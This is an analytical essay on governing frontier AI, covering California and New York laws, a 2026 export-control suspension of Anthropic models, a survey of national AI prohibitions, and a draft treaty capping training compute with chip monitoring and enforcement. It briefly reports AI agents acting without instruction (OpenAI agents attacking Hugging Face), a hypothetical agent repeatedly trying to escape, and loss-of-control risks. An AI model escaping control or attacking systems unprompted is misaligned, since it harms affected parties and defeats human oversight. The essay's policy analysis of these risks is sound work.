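California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. It requires the most of developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which addresses one of the reasons He Jiankui's confidants stayed quiet.

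The law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. It mainly makes a company's own published framework enforceable, since the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of it. If a framework promises a halt and the company carries on, the company has broken the law. But this also gives companies a reason to promise less, and it is harder to prove that a company broke a vague promise. A $1 million penalty would also have little effect on a decision about a product worth billions.

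Schwab and colleagues point to gaps in California's incident rules, citing a comparison with the EU's. Companies have no duty to report near misses, and the state has no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count. An agent that tried to escape 50 times and failed each time might therefore never appear in a report.

New York came closest to a red line. The RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the revised version appears to have dropped this prohibition. The law, which takes effect in January 2027, now mostly requires transparency. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and repeat violations carry penalties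 of up to $3 million.

The lost clause would have been difficult to enforce because it specified no test and left courts to decide what was unreasonable. Courts decide such questions in negligence cases, but usually after someone has been hurt. Still, the clause would have let the state argue that a company should not have released a model at all, which it cannot do under a law that only requires disclosure.

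Illinois has added a law on audits. Audits could check whether companies keep their own safety commitments, something OpenAI's embedded assessors do not do. But an auditor needs a standard, and if that standard is the company's own framework, a weak framework would make the audit easy to pass.

### The order that shut off Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government stopped the release of a frontier model without using any of these laws. Anthropic had recently released Fable 5, a publicly available version of its more restricted Mythos model. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered that no foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without an export licence, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all users, presumably because it could not reliably identify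 the foreign ones.

Two weeks later the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Fable 5 became publicly available again, while Mythos 5 remained limited to vetted organisations. The episode lasted 18 days. The AI Office took longer than that to send its first letter after gaining its powers.

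The order took effect quickly because officials already had a broad power to issue it and Anthropic obeyed at once. Officials did not have to prove that the model had crossed a threshold, because they had not published one. Anthropic thought the order rested on a misunderstanding about a possible jailbreak. The letter lifting the order mentioned "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach people not entitled to use them, but did not publicly explain what had changed. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the department never explained the controls.

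Another developer therefore could not learn from the case which test result to avoid, how much margin to leave, or which safeguards would get a model back on sale. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, and the company was fighting that decision in court. Without published reasons, outsiders could not tell whether the order responded to a danger or to that dispute.

The order was also poorly suited to the danger. Export controls depend on a user's nationality, so they would have let an American criminal use a model that a French hospital could not. They restricted access but did not stop Anthropic from training a more capable successor. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion that such controls fall far short for this reason, and wants an international ban on developing superintelligence.

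The federal government also acted informally. OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and at first gave it only to vetted partners. Sam Altman said extensive testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

Discretion has some merit, because nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance, and an official who sees a new one should not have to wait for a legislature. But the government can act quickly without keeping its reasons secret. A law could allow an immediate order for a few weeks, require the government to give its reasons within days (confidentially where they would help an attacker), and state what the company must show to end the order. Such a law would have allowed much the same suspension in June, and other companies would have learned something from it.

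### What twenty jurisdictions have forbidden

Outside the United States and China, governments have written many AI rules but few limits on capabilities. Schwab and colleagues studied the EU and 19 countries that host no frontier developer, including Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. They counted 127 prohibitions in laws, guidance, strategies and bills. Ninety forbid a use, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid an outcome, meaning a harmful result whatever the system's design or purpose.

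About half of the prohibitions on uses are legally binding, and about half specify a way to detect a breach. Of the prohibitions on capabilities, only a fifth (about five) are binding, and two fifths specify a way to detect a breach. None of the 127 prohibitions in the survey defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect.

Detection is weak even where the rules mention it. Of all the prohibitions, 56% do not address it. Most of the rest rely on the regulated company to monitor itself, and only 14% of them name somebody else to do it:

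127 × 0.44 × 0.14 ≈ 8

About eight of the 127 prohibitions identify an outside monitor. The absolute bans, which most resemble red lines, specify a means of detection less often than the conditional ones do, and 27 of the 39 specify none. Many of them are in criminal codes or ethics charters, where detection depends on a complaint or the police. Conditional bans more often belong to a regulatory system that already has inspectors.

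Legislatures have understandable reasons to prefer bans on uses to bans on capabilities. They can add a clause on AI to existing laws on fraud, elections or child protection, and courts know how to judge what a person did. A ban on a capability needs a test, a pass mark and somebody qualified to run the test. Most countries in the survey also have little power over the companies that build the models. They can't license a laboratory in San Francisco, for example, though they can prosecute a citizen who makes a fake video of a candidate.

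These bans are useful against harms that affect one victim at a time. If someone spreads a fake sexual image, the police can find that person, and punishment may deter others. The bans are much less useful against a weapon that could kill thousands, because they apply only after somebody has tried to use it. The survey found only one prohibition on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive cyber capabilities. It excluded defence and national-security law, which may contain others. Most countries also outlaw biological weapons, whether or not AI helped to make them, but those laws bind the maker and put no duty on the company whose model provided the instructions.

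A ban on uses is least suited to preventing loss of control. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, no user had told them to, so it would have been unclear whom to punish under a rule about what people may do with AI. Several jurisdictions address loss of control, but in incompatible ways, so a company's model could meet one standard and fail another. Under guidance in the United Arab Emirates, AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive people. An assessment framework in New South Wales covers self-replication and emergency switches, and India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions.

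Governments have been quicker to evaluate AI than to give anyone the power to act on the results. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, and according to Schwab and colleagues only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the most experienced, tests models that companies choose to submit and cannot order the companies to change anything. If it found that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, it could warn ministers and the company, but the company would still decide whether to release the model.

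## Proposals for a treaty that caps computing power

No AI law in Europe or the American states sets a level of capability at which a company must stop training. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, proposes something close to such a limit. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

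The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 71,000 people had signed by July 2026. In the campaign's own polling, 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo, according to Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, though people who agree with the statement may still dislike the sacrifices needed to carry it out.

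The statement's two conditions are much like those the 2015 summit set for gene-edited babies. Neither the statement nor the summit specified who would judge whether the conditions had been met, and He Jiankui decided for himself that he had complied with the summit's. A treaty on AI could give that decision to someone other than the developer.

Andrea Miotti of ControlAI argues in Persuasion that governments could enforce such a treaty because advanced AI depends on a large and visible industry. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia designs most of the chips. Data centres are also hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using free satellite images. Miotti wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then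 seek an international agreement. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, proposes the same two steps for Britain in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control.

Miotti also points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That is weaker support than it sounds, because deterrence probably explains much of this restraint. Deterrence discourages states from using weapons they already have, whereas this treaty would have to stop anyone from building the system.

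### What the draft agreement forbids

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and think AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe.

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the treaty's trigger is training compute. Any unauthorised training above its limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

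| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer discloses its code, data and expected compute, uses only listed techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

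The cap is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies could keep running those models but could not train new ones on that scale. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty was harsher on this point because it required its signatories to scrap existing warships.

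Scher and colleagues would rather have limited capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They therefore set the cap below the level at which they expected danger from 2025 methods, to leave a safety margin. They describe their numbers as guesses that need more study.

### Counting and gathering the chips

The draft measures computing power in multiples of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that its government had declared to an international technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

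Owners could keep their chips. Large data centres would stay where they are and be open to inspectors, while owners of small clusters would move them into monitored buildings and use them remotely. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them.

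The limit of 16 chips is meant to make forbidden training too slow to be worth attempting outside these sites. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the H100's theoretical speed at 16-bit precision. Then:

16 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 million seconds ≈ 18 days

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 160 million seconds ≈ 5 years

Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic and calculate that the largest cluster allowed to go undeclared could reach the monitored range in about a week and the cap in about two years. At the slower speed assumed here, 1,000 chips would reach the cap in about 29 days and 100,000 in seven hours. So the inspectors can tolerate missing a few very small clusters, but not a hidden data centre.

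The timetable looks too optimistic. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to find and gather every cluster above the limit. In an appendix's timeline, governments have found clusters above 10,000 chips by the first day and those above 100 by day 100, but they have two years to find the smallest. A government could therefore miss the deadline while acting in good faith, which would make it harder to tell a slow government from a dishonest one.

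### Why the draft restricts research too

A compute cap loosens by itself as engineers learn to train models more efficiently. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After three years, the same cap would admit:

3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times the effective training

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then achieve what had taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ when the treaty began. To keep the cap equally strict, governments would have to lower it to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP and reduce the cluster limit from 16 chips to about 0.6 of a chip, which would mean monitoring some individual machines. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

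Threefold is also the low end of the range cited in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which runs up to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, the cap would loosen more in one year than it would in three years at threefold. Some improvements also come suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

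The draft treaty bans research that would make general-purpose training much more efficient, let developers train dangerous models outside monitored sites, or produce better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Members could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited research. Their officials would interview researchers and track where they work, and American and Chinese auditors would be based in the organisations of most concern.

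Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, although around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. They admit that a few researchers developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers might go unnoticed.

The proposal cites several precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even in a private laboratory. An international centre founded in 1994 paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, which suggests offering AI researchers money as well as threatening them with penalties. The proposal also cites Asilomar, but a compulsory ban that might last for decades would be much more demanding than the restrictions there, which the scientists chose themselves and expected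 to revise.

### Who decides, and how members answer violations

An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would run the agreement and act only by consensus. It could also amend the treaty without the consent of the other member countries, so in practice two governments would decide when to end the prohibition. The commentary suggests waiting until alignment research has a years-long record of success and an established consensus on methods, but the treaty's articles do not require this. The treaty also gives no formal role to public agreement, which is one of the two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence.

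The consensus rule also weakens the inspections. A member that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and the accused country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval. But approval needs consensus, so as the draft is worded, the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a model for the draft, avoids this by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it. Even so, no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so an easier procedure does not guarantee that governments will be willing to accuse each other.

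The draft partly makes up for the veto by giving American and Chinese intelligence agencies everything the technical body learns, so each could reach its own conclusions even if the council reached none.

A country accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. If the council found against it, the council could demand closer monitoring, make it give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could take "protective actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the country taking it would have to state publicly the conditions for ending it. Other members would agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes of June 2025.

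Those precedents involve a country without nuclear weapons. An attack on a Chinese or American data centre could start a nuclear war, so the threat is much less believable against the two countries that matter most. Each would hold back mainly because it knew that if it resumed training, the other would too.

A country that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and give up or disable its large clusters, and it could still face protective actions afterwards. These terms are stricter than those of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea left despite the threat of sanctions, but it is unclear who would force a departing nuclear power to hand over its chips.

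### How each side would check the other

The draft relies on several kinds of checking because each would miss something.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | Chips that a buyer has not declared | Chips that left the recorded market | Companies hold records, but no treaty lets inspectors see them |
| Satellites, power data and site visits | Large data centres | Small clusters, and what the chips are computing | Satellites work now, while routine inspection would need a treaty |
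| Monitoring on the chips | Whether chips are training a model or running one | Chips outside the system, and tampering by a capable state | Prototypes |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects that employees know about | Projects whose few employees stay silent | Some national protections, but none on the scale the draft proposes |
| National intelligence | Projects that a government hides | Small projects with few people and chips | Already exists in the major powers |

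Cluster size matters most for detection by satellite and power data. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, which takes conspicuous electrical equipment. A thousand need 0.7 megawatts. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find sites of about 10,000 chips, but are unsure whether they would find sites of 1,000. By the earlier calculation, 1,000 chips could reach the cap in a month, so the other detection methods would have to find clusters of that size.

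Sales records help trace chips in groups of any size, except chips that were smuggled. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Many may be in small groups, but the treaty would still need to account for them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total.

Inspectors would also need to know what declared chips are doing. With current methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could allow only slow connections. They could also rerun some of the jobs an operator had declared and compare the results. Scher and colleagues expect tamper-resistant controls built into chips to take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need to be on site, and the operator would have to switch the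 chips off where that was not enough.

Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors already do comparable work, so governments have evidently been willing to let foreigners monitor sensitive sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared facilities, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments have declared 97 former weapons factories, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them.

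But arms control has worked despite failures that would defeat this treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons even though India, Pakistan and Israel built them outside it. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence must not be built even once. Compliance would also be harder to verify, because inspectors can watch a weapons factory being demolished, but nobody yet knows how to prove that a company has deleted every copy of a model.

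### How governments could lose the option

Barnett, who co-wrote the draft treaty, examines developments that could make any such restraint impossible later, even if governments came to want it. He lists 15 and judges four to be reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse.

A treaty that caps computing power could become unworkable if chips spread to too many places, more countries learned to make them, or states found ways to defeat the monitoring. More efficient algorithms, training spread across many small sites, or new methods that need less compute would erode the cap. Political changes could also rule out a treaty, for example if economies came to depend on constant AI progress, AI companies gained more influence, or the United States and China went to war.

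The most serious problems concern models that already exist. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as future training, which means monitoring far smaller clusters. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett thinks that if a developer published a dangerous model, it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running it.

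He includes models that could substantially help to build dangerous successors. This matters because Scher and colleagues would let companies keep running existing models, reasoning in August 2025 that it was not obvious those models could advance AI research much by themselves. A year later Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research, and METR attributed most of the company's faster progress to AI. People still directed the research, so the assumption may still partly hold. But a treaty signed now would probably need to require monitoring of how companies use their best models, which Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

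Barnett sees no clear point of no return, and therefore wants governments to act before they are sure they will need a halt. He recommends five things:

- finding out where AI chips are, and encouraging small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips
- keeping chip manufacturing in few countries
- developing monitoring that can withstand attacks by states
- requiring companies to report capabilities and incidents
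- sharing information between the United States and China.

None of these measures would stop AI development, and several would also be useful for milder rules. Keeping manufacturing concentrated will be the hardest for other countries to accept, since they would stay dependent on a few suppliers. The US–China incident channel agreed in September 2026 is a small step towards sharing information. Scher and colleagues place a similar channel in the second of six stages, two stages before their full treaty takes effect.

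### Objections and replies

**Superintelligence does not exist, and nobody can define it.** The draft instead regulates training compute, which inspectors can measure without defining superintelligence. The policy against creating mirror bacteria is also one precedent for acting before a danger exists. But a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would forbid many models that are probably harmless, and it might miss a dangerous one trained by a more efficient method. Supporters have to defend the cap as a deliberately cautious estimate, and they need a credible process for changing it.

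One objection to a treaty is that rivals will cheat. Browne and Miotti answer that no government gains from a system that could overpower it. Like a taboo, though, this argument would restrain only governments that believed it applied to their own systems. Scher and colleagues do not rely on trust, and they make a good case that a large project would be hard to hide, given the chips, electricity and people it needs.

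Open cheating is harder to deal with, because the treaty leaves the chips in place. A government that expelled the inspectors and took over a million H100s could, at the speed assumed earlier, complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the cap, in about 29 days. Nobody knows whether a run of that size would be enough to produce superintelligence, but other countries would have very little time to respond. If governments destroyed the chips and the chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to keep both so that people could go on using existing AI. That choice seems politically necessary, but it makes the treaty much more fragile.

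By one estimate, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and someone else would catch up in perhaps two years if both countries paused.

One objection is that the treaty would give governments too much power. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the monitoring of researchers and computers, but they argue that the present course is worse, because superintelligence could put perhaps one to ten people in control of an unrivalled technology. They would also limit officials' authority and have several countries oversee it.

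This reply will persuade only people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon. Everyone else would see a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection from a doubtful threat. Governments would also still have to choose between watching researchers more closely and watching more computers, including ordinary ones, because algorithms improve when research is less restricted. In the United States, a ban on publishing would also face a constitutional challenge, since the courts have never settled whether the government can treat privately produced nuclear information as secret from the moment it is created.

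**The world would lose the benefits of better AI.** People would keep today's models and could still develop specialised systems for medicine or science, but they would lose any discoveries that more capable general-purpose models might have made. Investors in larger data centres would lose money. Scher and colleagues concede these losses, but argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify them. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents did not, so the argument can't rest on expert agreement.

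A long halt makes the loss larger. AI companies hope to use AI to speed up safety research, which might make a short pause enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the hardest problems and that stronger ones may be unsafe to rely on. They want a treaty that could last for decades but that governments could end sooner. That is reasonable if the problem is as hard as they fear, though the two governments on the council would also have to agree that the problem had been solved.

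**It is too late, because dangerous models already exist.** This objection has become stronger since the draft appeared. By September 2026 OpenAI had released a model that it rated Critical for cyberattacks, with its most dangerous functions restricted. A training cap would not affect that model, and if OpenAI agreed to delete it, no inspector could confirm that it had. The cap could still prevent stronger models, which is the treaty's main purpose. It would need to be combined with controls on running the most capable existing models, including inspections at the companies that hold them. Those controls would become less reliable each time a developer published a model's weights or a thief copied them.
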